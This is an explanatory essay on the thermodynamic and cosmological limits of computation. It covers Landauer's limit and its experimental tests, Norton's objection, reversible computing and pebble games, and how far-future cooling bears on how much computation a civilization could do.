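# The physical limits of computation and how much value an AI civilization could realize

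## What background in physics and cosmology does the question need?

The laws of physics limit how much information a given amount of matter and energy can process, and the expansion of the universe limits how much matter and energy anyone can ever collect. Suppose a civilization that runs on computers controls one star like the Sun, with its planets, and can get nothing more. The star and planets have a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which by E = mc² is equivalent to roughly 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules. How much computation the civilization can do with them depends on how much energy each step uses and where the waste heat goes. It may also depend on when the computation happens, since the sky that absorbs the heat is getting colder.

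Writers on the long-term future count how much thinking a civilization could do because thinking can stand in for whatever the civilization values. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković give the reasoning in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on whether advanced civilizations would sit idle until the universe is colder. Some theories of value rank states of the world, and good states take resources to produce. More resources can support more happy minds if happiness is the goal, or more inquiry and storage if knowledge is the goal. Other theories place value in actions, but an action with any discernible effect changes information too. Sandberg et al. therefore argue that, on either view, the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value a civilization could create, even if information is not what it ultimately wants. A later section tests this assumption,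 but much of the physics would still apply if it were false. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the same accounting applies to a civilization that prefers galactic-scale art projects and loses its resources to friction.

### Bits, entropy and free energy

A bit is the information needed to identify which of two equally likely options is the actual one. A box with a partition down the middle and one gas particle inside can physically represent a bit, with the particle on the left side meaning 0 and on the right side meaning 1.

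Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with what an observer knows about it. Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A particle that could be in either half of a box has twice as many possible arrangements as one known to be in the left half, so the missing bit of information about its location adds k ln 2 to the entropy.

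Now suppose N gas particles fill the left half of the box and the right half is empty. If somebody pulls out the partition, the gas spreads through the box and its entropy rises by Nk ln 2, but it does no work. If the partition is instead a sliding piston linked to a weight, the gas pushes the piston across and lifts the weight. If heat from a warm room keeps the gas at a steady temperature T, a slow expansion yields NkT ln 2 of work, the most that the second law of thermodynamics (total entropy never falls) allows. For a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ particles) at room temperature, that is about 1,700 joules, enough to raise a ten-kilogram weight by 17 metres.

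The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, so the gas has as much energy after the expansion as before. But it has lost free energy, F = U − TS, where U is the total energy and S is the entropy. The fall in F is the most work a system can do in surroundings at temperature T. Here U didn't change and S rose by Nk ln 2, so F fell by NkT ln 2. The energy that raised the weight came from the room as heat, and the gas could turn that heat into work because its entropy was lower at the start.

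Negentropy measures that order. Bennett and colleagues define it as S_max − S, the difference between the most entropy a system could have at the same energy and the entropy it has. Dividing by k ln 2 converts it to bits. The gas had N bits of negentropy when it was in the left half and none once it had spread out. The maximum entropy depends on the kind of particles, on conserved quantities such as electric charge, and on the volume the system can fill. A computer uses up negentropy when it erases a bit, which means resetting the bit to a standard state regardless of what it held before.

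An object can hold a lot of energy but little negentropy. A kilogram of rock at a uniform 300 K contains plenty of heat, but it cannot do work by itself. All its parts are at the same temperature, so no heat flows between them to drive an engine. Leaving aside chemical and nuclear reactions, the rock's entropy is already as high as its energy allows.

If one such rock is at 400 K and another is at 200 K, however, an engine can run on the heat that flows between them. If the engine's work goes into erasing bits and returns to the rocks as heat, the engine can run until both rocks reach 300 K. Their combined energy stays the same, but if each rock takes 800 joules to warm by one degree, their total entropy rises by about 94 joules per kelvin. The pair therefore started with about 10²⁵ bits of negentropy.

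### Reservoirs and heat baths

The rocks are reservoirs in the sense that Bennett and colleagues give the word: finite systems that a civilization can control and draw on, as it could a star or a battery. A heat bath is a body of surroundings so large that absorbing heat does not change its temperature. The standard example is the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left from the early universe. (Some authors call the infinite system a "reservoir", so usage varies.)

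The energy needed to get rid of entropy depends on where the entropy goes. A heat bath is already at maximum entropy for its energy, so adding entropy ΔS to it requires adding at least TΔS of heat, where T is the bath's temperature. The energy required therefore falls as the bath gets colder. A reservoir that still has negentropy can absorb the same entropy with no change in its total energy, using up one bit of negentropy for each bit of entropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. Sandberg and colleagues' case for waiting assumes that a civilization must put its entropy into a bath, but Bennett and colleagues object that it can use such a reservoir for a very long time.

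A bath at a different temperature can also make it possible to extract work from a reservoir that can do none alone. For example, an engine can't run on the uniformly warm rock by itself, but it can run on the heat that flows from the rock to a sky at 2.7 K.

### An expanding, cooling universe

Cosmologists track the expansion of space with the scale factor a(t), which gives the distance between two far-apart galaxies as a multiple of today's distance. When a doubles, so does the wavelength of any light crossing the space between them. A photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, and the background radiation therefore cools in step with the expansion:

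T(t) = T₀ / a(t), where T₀ is today's 2.7 K.

How fast the scale factor a grows depends on what the universe contains. For space with no overall curvature, the rule is (ȧ/a)² = 8πGρ/3, where ȧ is the rate at which a grows, G is Newton's constant and ρ is the density of everything present. Matter thins out as space expands, but a cosmological constant keeps the same density because it is the energy of empty space itself. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put that density at about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre, equivalent to three or four hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. As matter thins out, the cosmological constant comes to make up nearly all of ρ. The total density then stops falling, ȧ/a settles at a fixed rate H, and a grows exponentially, as e^(Ht). Distances then double roughly every 12 billion years.

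Exponential expansion gives every observer a horizon. A galaxy at distance d recedes at speed Hd, which reaches the speed of light at d = c/H, or about 18 billion light years by Krauss and Starkman's figures. A signal that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now beyond that distance. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together against the expansion, so each bound cluster will eventually be alone inside its horizon.

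The horizon also puts a floor under the temperature. According to quantum theory, an observer in an exponentially expanding universe receives faint thermal radiation associated with the horizon itself, at the de Sitter temperature (after the astronomer Willem de Sitter):

T_dS = ħH / 2πk ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The figure corresponds to today's expansion rate; the somewhat slower final rate gives about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, a difference too small to matter here. Radiation this cold has a typical wavelength longer than the distance to the horizon.

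To cool from 2.7 K to the floor, the background must fall by thirty orders of magnitude, which takes about a hundred doublings of the scale factor. At 12 billion years per doubling, that is 1.2 trillion years; Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion. After that the background gets no colder if the cosmological constant really is constant, which some recent evidence on dark energy puts in doubt. Stars will still be shining a trillion years from now, so a computer near one would have to be shielded or moved away to benefit from the cold background.

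### A timeline of the far future

*A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1996) gives the fullest timetable for the universe's future. Adams and Laughlin wrote it shortly before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, but most of the events it describes take place inside a single galaxy or object, where the acceleration makes little difference.

| Years from now | Event |
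|---|---|
| about 10¹¹ | Expansion isolates each bound cluster of galaxies |
| about 10¹² | The background radiation reaches the de Sitter temperature |
| about 10¹⁴ | Ordinary stars burn out and star formation stops |
| about 10¹⁹ | Galaxies have lost most of their dead stars to intergalactic space |
| more than 10³⁴ for the best-tested modes | Protons decay, if they decay at all |
| about 10⁶⁵ | Black holes of stellar mass evaporate |
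| about 10⁹⁸ | Black holes with the mass of a galaxy evaporate |

Galaxy clusters become isolated early, after about 120 billion years for a typical cluster, according to an estimate cited by Sandberg and colleagues. Krauss and Starkman calculate that within 150 billion years, light from everything outside the local supercluster will be stretched by a factor of more than 5,000. In a little over two trillion years, the factor will pass 10⁵³ and even the most energetic gamma rays will have wavelengths larger than the horizon, so astronomers then could learn nothing new about the large-scale universe.

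Small stars last far longer than large ones. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass burns for about 10¹³ years, a thousand times as long as the Sun, and Adams and Laughlin expect galaxies to run out of gas for new stars at around 10¹⁴ years. Energy will still be available after the stars burn out, because a typical star radiates away less than a tenth of one percent of its mass in its lifetime. The remnants stay in the galaxy until close encounters with one another fling most of them out. Between 1 and 10 percent of the galaxy's mass ends up in the central black hole.

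Whether ordinary matter lasts beyond that depends on whether protons decay. Grand unified theories, which treat three of the four fundamental forces as aspects of one, generally predict that they do, but nobody has observed it. Experimenters look for decay by watching a vast number of protons at once. Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water under a mountain in Japan, has more than 11,000 light sensors on its inner walls to detect the flash that a decay would produce. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0*, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues (2020) analysed its data from 1996 to 2018, the equivalent of watching about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons for a year. They found no decay into a positron and a neutral pion, the mode that many of the theories favour. At 90 percent confidence, the proton's lifetime for that mode exceeds 2.4 × 10³⁴ years.

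Newer searches have also found no evidence of proton decay. In *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) found one candidate event for each mode, compatible with the background from atmospheric neutrinos, and set limits of 7.2 × 10³³ and 4.5 × 10³³ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) sets a limit of 1.7 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and an invisible massless particle.

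Each of these limits covers only one way a proton could decay. Takahashi (2026), writing for the Particle Data Group, which compiles the measurements of particle physics, lists limits as high as 3.4 × 10³⁴ years for a single mode of decay, but only 9 × 10²⁹ years for a proton that vanishes into particles no detector can see. The lower limit comes from the SNO+ experiment, which, according to the Particle Data Group's *p MEAN LIFE*, looked for the gamma rays an oxygen nucleus would emit after one of its protons vanished. The familiar figure of 10³⁴ years therefore holds only for the best-tested modes. This hardly matters to a civilization deciding whether to wait for a colder sky, since even the lower limit is more than seventeen orders of magnitude longer than the wait.

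Experiments have set no upper limit on the proton's lifetime. Adams and Laughlin gathered theoretical estimates ranging from 10³² to 10²⁰⁰ years and worked mostly with 10³⁷ years. If protons decay on that timescale, planets and dead stars will disintegrate, leaving black holes as the last large stores of energy.

Black holes disappear last because they radiate so weakly. A black hole's temperature is inversely proportional to its mass, and its lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass. One as heavy as the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K. The cosmic background is now 2.7 K, so such a hole absorbs more than it emits, and it can start to shrink only when the background has cooled below the hole's temperature. A hole of 10¹¹ solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ K, which is still far above the de Sitter floor, so it too eventually evaporates. Adams and Laughlin expect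 little to remain after 10¹⁰⁰ years except photons of enormous wavelength, neutrinos, electrons and positrons.

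## What is the least energy a computation can use?

A computer that erases a bit in surroundings at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat on average. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this in 1961, and physicists now call it the Landauer limit. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's computers use vastly more, but a civilization living on a fixed stock of energy would have good reason to get close to the limit.

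### Where the limit comes from

Erasing the bit in the one-particle box means making the particle end up on the left, whichever side it started on. Two possible starting states become one final state, so if both were equally likely, the entropy of the box falls by k ln 2.

The laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state, so the difference between "started left" and "started right" cannot vanish. It has to pass into the surroundings, raising their entropy by at least k ln 2. If the surroundings are a heat bath at temperature T, they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) gives much the same argument.

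A piston does the job in practice. Pull out the partition, so that the particle wanders through the whole volume V, then push a piston slowly from the right-hand wall to the middle and put the partition back. The particle's collisions resist the piston with an average pressure of kT/V, so the work is

W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The particle stays at the temperature of the room, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

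In 1929, Leo Szilard described an engine that runs the same compression backwards. With the partition in place, an observer finds out which side the particle is on and puts a piston against the empty side. The particle pushes the piston back and lifts a weight, turning kT ln 2 of heat from the room into work. Repeating this forever would violate the second law, but the observer now holds a record of where the particle was and needs a blank memory for the next round. Clearing the record takes at least the kT ln 2 of work that the engine produced. Bennett explains that the observation itself need not use any energy, because copying a bit into a blank memory loses no information.

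Barnett and Vaccaro (2013), in *Beyond Landauer erasure*, derive the limit without any box. Their memory has two states of equal energy, in contact with a bath. Somebody slowly raises the energy E of state 1, and the memory is less and less likely to be in it: the probability is 1/(1 + e^(E/kT)). Raising the level takes work only when the memory occupies it, so the average total is

W = ∫ dE / (1 + e^(E/kT)), from 0 to infinity, = kT ln 2.

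By the time the gap reaches 3kT, 93 percent of the work has already been done, and the memory is still in the wrong state about 5 percent of the time. Less reliable erasure therefore takes less energy, and a procedure that succeeds 80 percent of the time needs at least 0.19kT.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Landauer limit | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
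| The cosmic background today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.9 × 10²² |
| The de Sitter floor | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

The last column is the whole attraction of waiting for a colder sky, which a later section examines.

Bennett distinguishes between erasing random data and erasing the bits inside an ordinary computation. Erasing random data moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings and need not create any. The bits inside an ordinary computation have no entropy to remove, because the program and its input determine their values. Erasing one of these bits with a procedure built to handle either value still dissipates kT ln 2 of energy, which creates new entropy. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand without doing any work and then using work to compress it again. Reversible computing, the subject of the next section, avoids this waste.

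### What the experiments measured

Half a century passed before anyone could measure so little heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first test, done in 2012, in full. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second, creating two wells, about a micrometre apart, where the bead could sit. At full laser power, the bead would hop between wells about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water cell so the flow dragged the bead towards the left-hand well, and turned the laser up again. They filmed the bead and calculated the heat from its path, repeating each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

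The average heat released fell as the procedure got slower, and levelled off at 0.72kT, close to the predicted minimum of 0.693kT. That minimum applies only to the average. Individual runs often released less heat, and in some the bead absorbed heat because random collisions with water molecules had done the work.

A weakness of the 2012 result is that Bérut and colleagues averaged the heat over successful runs only, and the bead ended in the correct well at most about 95 percent of the time. In one slow batch, with 80 percent success, the heat was 0.59kT for the successful runs but 0.26kT over all runs. The lower figure is still above the 0.19kT minimum for erasure that unreliable, but the choice of runs makes a large difference. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer therefore describe the first test as one of partial erasure.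 They replaced the laser wells with a trap that keeps measuring a particle's position and pushes it as if it were in whatever wells the experimenters choose. The earlier team had lacked this control over the shape of the wells, according to the review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2014) measured the energy needed to erase bits in a system closer to a hard disk than a bead in water is. Each bit was a magnetic island less than 100 nanometres across, magnetized either up or down. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and another pushed the magnets into the "1" state. Five trials at room temperature gave 6.1 ± 1.4 zeptojoules per bit (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules), and a separate set gave 4.2 ± 0.9. The first result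 is a little over two standard errors above the limit of 2.9 zeptojoules, which the team attributed mainly to magnets being misaligned by about a degree. The experiment is good evidence that a practical kind of memory can come within a factor of about two of the limit, but weaker evidence for the limit's exact value.

Experiments on quantum systems are also consistent with Landauer's limit. *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) describes a crystal of magnetic molecules that reached the limit while still switching fast, because the magnetization could tunnel through the barrier instead of climbing over it. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* covers a Szilard engine built from a single electron near 0.1 K, which extracted almost kT ln 2 of work per bit. It also reports a control operation that erased nothing and dissipated only 0.01kT on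 a bit stored with an energy of 30kT, which shows that the heat comes from erasing information rather than handling it.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) tested a more general relation between entropy and energy. The researchers cut the link between two clouds of ultracold rubidium and treated one part of the resulting quantum field as the system and the rest as its environment. The changes in entropy and energy matched theory, but the experiment did not involve erasing a bit of information.

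In February 2026, Dago and Bellon reported an apparent violation of the Landauer limit in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*. Their memory was a tiny vibrating cantilever, with electronics that created the two wells by switching a voltage whenever the cantilever crossed the middle. When they delayed the switch slightly, erasure used only 78 percent of the limit. However, the electronics had to store which well the cantilever had come from, and the measured work did not include the energy needed to clear that record. With a long enough delay, the measured work would drop to zero and the omitted energy would be exactly kT ln 2.

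### Why fast erasure costs more

A bead dragged through water meets resistance in proportion to its speed. Halving the time for the trip doubles the speed and the drag, and so doubles the energy lost to friction over the same distance. For an erasure lasting a time τ, the average cost is therefore roughly

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B depends on the friction and on how far apart the two states are. In the 2012 experiment B was about 8 seconds, so a ten-second erasure cost more than twice the limit.

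Better hardware makes B much smaller. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) studies erasure using a cantilever that swings about 1,090 times a second. Very slow erasures came within 1 percent of the limit, and B was about four swings, or four milliseconds. An erasure lasting ten swings takes about 1.1kT of work.

The formula breaks down for erasures shorter than about two swings. The cantilever then has no time to pass heat to the air, so squeezing two states into one warms the memory. Its temperature doubles, and the minimum energy rises from kT ln 2 to kT. A simple procedure also becomes unreliable at this speed, because the hot cantilever jumps back over the barrier. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to design better procedures, which failed at most about 1 percent of the time and used close to kT.

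Taking twice as long to erase a bit halves the extra energy that speed requires. A civilization with trillions of years ahead of it could therefore erase slowly, provided it had enough memory to keep many slow operations going at once.

### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton thinks that Landauer's principle has never had a sound general proof. In *A Hot Mess* (2019), he first objects to the entropy that the standard argument assigns to a memory. Boltzmann's formula applies to states that a system actually moves among. A working memory must stay in one state to store a bit, so a device that holds an unknown bit is in one state before erasure and one state afterwards. On this view, erasure only moves the particle, and the k ln 2 of entropy comes from the step in the usual procedure that removes the partition and lets the particle move freely.

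Norton's other objection, if correct, would raise the minimum energy of computation. Because of the thermal motion of molecules, a process that creates no entropy is as likely to run backwards as forwards. To make the final state W times as probable as the initial one, the process must create k ln W of entropy. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times the k ln 2 in Landauer's principle. Odds of a trillion to one require about 28k, or forty times Landauer's figure. He argues that every step of a molecular-scale computation must create this entropy, whether or not it erases anything.

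The physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan replied in a letter to the journal Inference (2019). They say an operator who moves the particle without letting it roam needs one routine for a particle on the left and another for a particle on the right. The operator must know which to use, so the bit remains in the operator's memory and hasn't been erased. Erasure in Landauer's sense means using a single routine that works on any data. They also analyse a particle in one of N wells. Lowering the barriers between the wells raises the particle's entropy by k ln N, and slowly confining it to one well again takes kT ln N of work, which for two wells is the Landauer limit. Norton answered that their account describes how computers usually operate but doesn't prove that every possible eraser must work that way.

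Bennett had already answered a proposal for an eraser of the kind Norton has in mind. Norton and John Earman had imagined a machine that runs program L if the particle is on the left and program R if it is on the right, with each program ending by setting the memory to L. Neither program loses information by itself, but both have to return to the same opening instruction to start the next cycle, and by then nothing in the machine records which program it just ran. Merging the two possible histories erases information, so the machine must dissipate energy at that step.

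I think that reply succeeds against the particular machine, though not against the complaint about proof. <br>

Bennett grants that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, so it cannot independently support that law. This matters a good deal in the philosophy of physics but little for a civilization's energy budget, because anyone who accepts that the second law applies to memories and their operators can use the limit.

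The fluctuation objection is harder to dismiss. In the slow cantilever erasures, fewer than one in a thousand failed, yet the work done on the memory was close to kT ln 2. Norton's formula requires about 7k of entropy for a failure rate that low. Both can be right only if the apparatus produces the rest of the entropy, and the experiments did not count the energy the electronics consumed. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version of their magnetic device would lose further energy in generating the fields. Perhaps one large driver could switch many bits at once, so that each bit's share of the energy loss is small, but no experiment has shown this for a complete machine.

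Either way, kT ln 2 is still the minimum energy needed to erase a random bit into a heat bath, because fluctuations can only increase the energy required. Researchers still dispute how closely a whole computer could approach that minimum. Even a factor of forty is small compared with the factor of 10³⁰ between the sky's temperature today and the lowest it could reach.

### Paying with something other than energy

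The limit applies to energy only because a heat bath takes in energy along with entropy. *Information erasure without an energy cost* (Vaccaro and Barnett, 2010) replaces the bath with a large collection of particles whose spins point up or down. Both directions have the same energy but differ in angular momentum, a conserved quantity that measures rotation. The memory is another such spin, and it exchanges angular momentum with the collection until the two are in balance. If most of the collection is down, this leaves the memory more likely to be down too. An operation then links the memory to a fresh spin, so that "up" now means both are up and requires twice as much angular momentum. Another exchange makes "up" even less likely, and repeating the cycle drives the memory towards "down", much as raising an energy level does in the ordinary derivation.

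Erasing a bit with a collection of spins takes at least ħ ln 2 / ln[(1 − α)/α] of angular momentum, where α is the fraction of spins that point up. If a quarter of them point up, that is about 0.63ħ, and the minimum energy is zero. Barnett and Vaccaro extended the rule to any conserved quantity, or a mixture of several.

Erasure with real spins would take some energy, because a stray magnetic field gives the two directions slightly different energies. It would also have to finish before the spins exchange heat with their surroundings. The scheme still obeys the second law, since the collection becomes more disordered with every bit it absorbs. Croucher and Vaccaro (2021), in *Memory erasure with finite-sized spin reservoir*, calculated that a finite collection erases less information than an infinite one and works less well with each reuse. The spins are another reservoir in the sense of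 the previous section. Erasure uses up their negentropy even when it uses no energy, so a civilization could not erase forever with a box of aligned spins.

### How far today's chips are from the limit

According to Nvidia's specifications, its Blackwell Ultra, one of the leading AI chips in 2026, draws up to 1,400 watts and performs up to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second. That is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, roughly 30 million times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

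But one arithmetic operation involves many erasures. A textbook circuit for multiplying two four-bit whole numbers has about 64 logic gates, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes about 160 more. Each new calculation overwrites the output of every gate. Chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so each involves something like 110 erasures, which together require at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The chip uses about 300,000 times that much energy. The count is rough, since real circuits differ and also spend energy on moving data, but it accounts for two of the seven orders of magnitude in the gap.

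Conventional chips can close only part of the gap. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that ordinary silicon technology could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. That would be over 400 times better than Blackwell Ultra's rated figure, but each operation would still use about 70,000 times kT ln 2. Their estimate counts the energy for switching transistors, charging the wires between them and replacing the current that leaks away. The wires account for a large part of this energy because a chip has to charge and discharge them to move a bit, even when the logic at either end could run on far less.

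## Can reversible computing avoid that cost?

A conventional chip wastes the energy on its wires because it lets the charge drain to ground instead of reusing it for the next operation. It also erases information at nearly every gate, so the Landauer limit would set a minimum on its energy use even if the wires were perfect. Reversible computing addresses both losses. Its gates never turn two states into the same state, so the Landauer limit does not apply to them, and physicists know of no other law that sets a minimum energy for such a step. But a reversible computer still has to correct random errors, which uses up negentropy however good the engineering is.

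### Gates that keep their inputs

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. When the four possible inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of information and the output carries about 0.81, so about 1.19 bits are lost.

The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping its inputs. It has three inputs, a, b and c, and three outputs. It passes a and b through unchanged and flips c if a and b are both 1.

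| Input (a b c) | Output (a b c) |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Each of the eight inputs produces a different output, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits. If c starts as 0, it ends as a AND b. If c starts as 1, it ends as the opposite, a NAND b, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 makes c a copy of b.

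But every reversible AND gate needs a blank bit to hold its result. A circuit with a million AND gates fills a million bits with unneeded intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates were meant to avoid.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

Landauer saw this problem in 1961 and thought that saving intermediate results would only postpone the erasure. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) showed that the machine can clear these results by running the program backwards, because the program and its input determine them. That would also turn the answer back into the input, so the machine first copies the answer into blank memory. Yves Lecerf had described reversible programs in 1963, but he treated them as pure mathematics and the idea attracted little attention.

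Suppose a machine has to find out whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1. It has three blank work bits, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and a blank bit for the answer. If all four inputs are 1, the run goes like this:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip w₁ if a and b are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip w₂ if c and d are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Flip w₃ if w₁ and w₂ are 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
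| 4. Copy w₃ into the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The work bits end up blank whatever the inputs are. A machine that stopped after step 4 would have to erase three bits before it could use them again, which releases at least 3kT ln 2 of heat. Over a million runs, it would erase three million bits. Bennett's method erases none, but it takes seven operations per run instead of four.

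The machine also has to keep its input, since the answer "no" is compatible with fifteen different inputs. Bennett showed that a machine can get rid of the input too if the answer determines it uniquely. This takes a second program, which may run much more slowly than the original, to calculate the input from the answer.

### Trading time for memory

In the 1973 design, a program of v steps takes about 4v steps on the reversible machine. Running everything backwards doubles the number of steps, and splitting each step into one that writes and one that moves along the tape doubles it again. Memory is the greater problem, because the machine writes one record for every step of the original program. A trillion-step program needs a trillion records, even if the original fitted in a few megabytes.

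Bennett published a scheme in 1989 that uses less memory. It divides the program into segments and saves the machine's complete state only at the end of some of them. Computer scientists usually describe it as a game played with pebbles on a row of squares, one for each segment. A pebble on square 5 means that the memory holds the state at the end of segment 5. A player may place or remove a pebble only if there is one on the square before it, because the machine needs the earlier state to recalculate the later one. The start always counts as having a pebble, and the aim is to finish with a single pebble on the last square.

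For a program with four segments, the simple method places pebbles on 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then removes 3, 2 and 1. That takes seven moves and four pebbles. The player can use only three pebbles by making nine moves: place 1 and 2, remove 1, place 3 and 4, remove 3, put 1 back, and then remove 2 and 1. The same method works for longer programs if the player treats each half as a shorter game.

| Strategy for 1,024 segments | Most pebbles in use | Moves |
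|---|---|---|
| Place every pebble, then remove them | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Divide into 32 groups of 32 | 63 | 3,969 |
| Divide in half ten times | 11 | 59,049 |

Repeated halving cuts the memory by a factor of about 90 but takes 29 times as many moves as the simple method. Its running time grows roughly as T^1.58, where T is the original program's running time. Dividing into more parts can bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 1, though the strategy needs more pebbles as it does so. The memory still grows only as S log T, where S is the original program's memory use.

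At the far end of this trade-off, a reversible machine can use about as much memory as the original if it is allowed exponentially more time. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* conjectures that any general method of making programs reversible requires more time, more memory or both. The paper proves this for programs that can consult an "oracle", a black box that answers certain questions in one step. It also proves this without an oracle for a case in which the input is read-only.

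Some programs avoid most of this overhead. For example, a simulation of particles that obey reversible laws of motion can run reversibly without storing a history. For other programs, a civilization with trillions of years available could probably spare the extra time more easily than the extra memory, which requires matter.

### The physical costs that remain

Edward Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, whose collisions carry out the logic. It would run at a constant speed without using any energy, as long as nothing outside disturbed the balls. A more realistic machine has parts that exchange heat with their surroundings. Bennett explains that the energy such a machine dissipates per step is proportional to the force driving it forwards, and approaches zero as the machine slows down. The enzymes that copy DNA are a natural example of such a machine,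 although they dissipate 20 to 100 kT per step.

Thermal motion can carry a machine of this kind backwards as well as forwards. *Energy cost versus speed*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives the minimum energy per step as kT ln r, where r is how many times more likely the machine is to go forwards than backwards. If r is 1.01, each step dissipates about 0.01kT, or about 1/70 of the Landauer limit, but the machine makes about 200 random moves for every step of net progress. This weakens Norton's objection that every step must create several k of entropy to be reliable, because a machine that can tolerate going backwards needs a high r only at the end, to keep it in its finished state.

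Random errors are harder to deal with. A cosmic ray or an unusually energetic molecule can flip a bit, and running the program backwards won't remove the mistake because the program didn't cause it. The quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney makes this point in his blog post *Reversible Computation isn't Free* (2017), which describes error correction as pumping noise out of the computer, which amounts to clearing bits. The Landauer limit therefore applies to reversible computers too, but their minimum energy use depends on how much noise leaks in, not on how many operations they perform.

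Errors that occur with a small probability p at each step add about p log₂(e/p) bits of entropy per step, where e is about 2.718. For one error in 10¹⁵ steps, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per step. Each error accounts for about 50 bits, most of them needed to identify the step where it happened. A practical error-correcting scheme will erase more than this, because it also has to check the steps where no error occurred.

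Making blank memory also takes resources. Bennett (1982) points out that a tape full of zeros can do useful work as it becomes random, much as a compressed gas does when it expands. Turning random matter into blank memory must therefore use up at least as much order as the blank memory contains. Schulman and Vazirani devised a reversible procedure that concentrates the order in many slightly ordered quantum bits into a few, leaving the rest completely random. The procedure moves order but doesn't create any. A computer that clears its own work bits by uncomputing can reuse them, so it needs a supply of blank memory only once.

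Each answer a civilization keeps uses up blank memory. If it later wants the space back and can't recalculate the answer from something it still has, it must use the full amount of energy needed to erase it. The same is true of data from outside, such as a telescope's readings, which no program could have predicted. Gidney notes that reading out a result also takes energy, because the reader has to amplify it, but that input and output matter little in a long computation. A civilization would save the most energy by uncomputing everything except a few short answers. Whether running a mind and then uncomputing it creates anything of value is a separate question.

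### Why there is a best speed

Friction favours slow steps, but a slow computer gives errors more time to occur. Suppose that, as in slow erasure, a step lasting a time τ loses kTb/τ to friction, where b depends on the hardware. Errors arrive at a constant rate γ, and correcting each one takes an energy of ckT. The energy per step is then

E = kT (b/τ + cγτ).

Halving the speed halves the friction term and doubles the error term. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

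τ = √(b/cγ), where E = 2kT √(bcγ).

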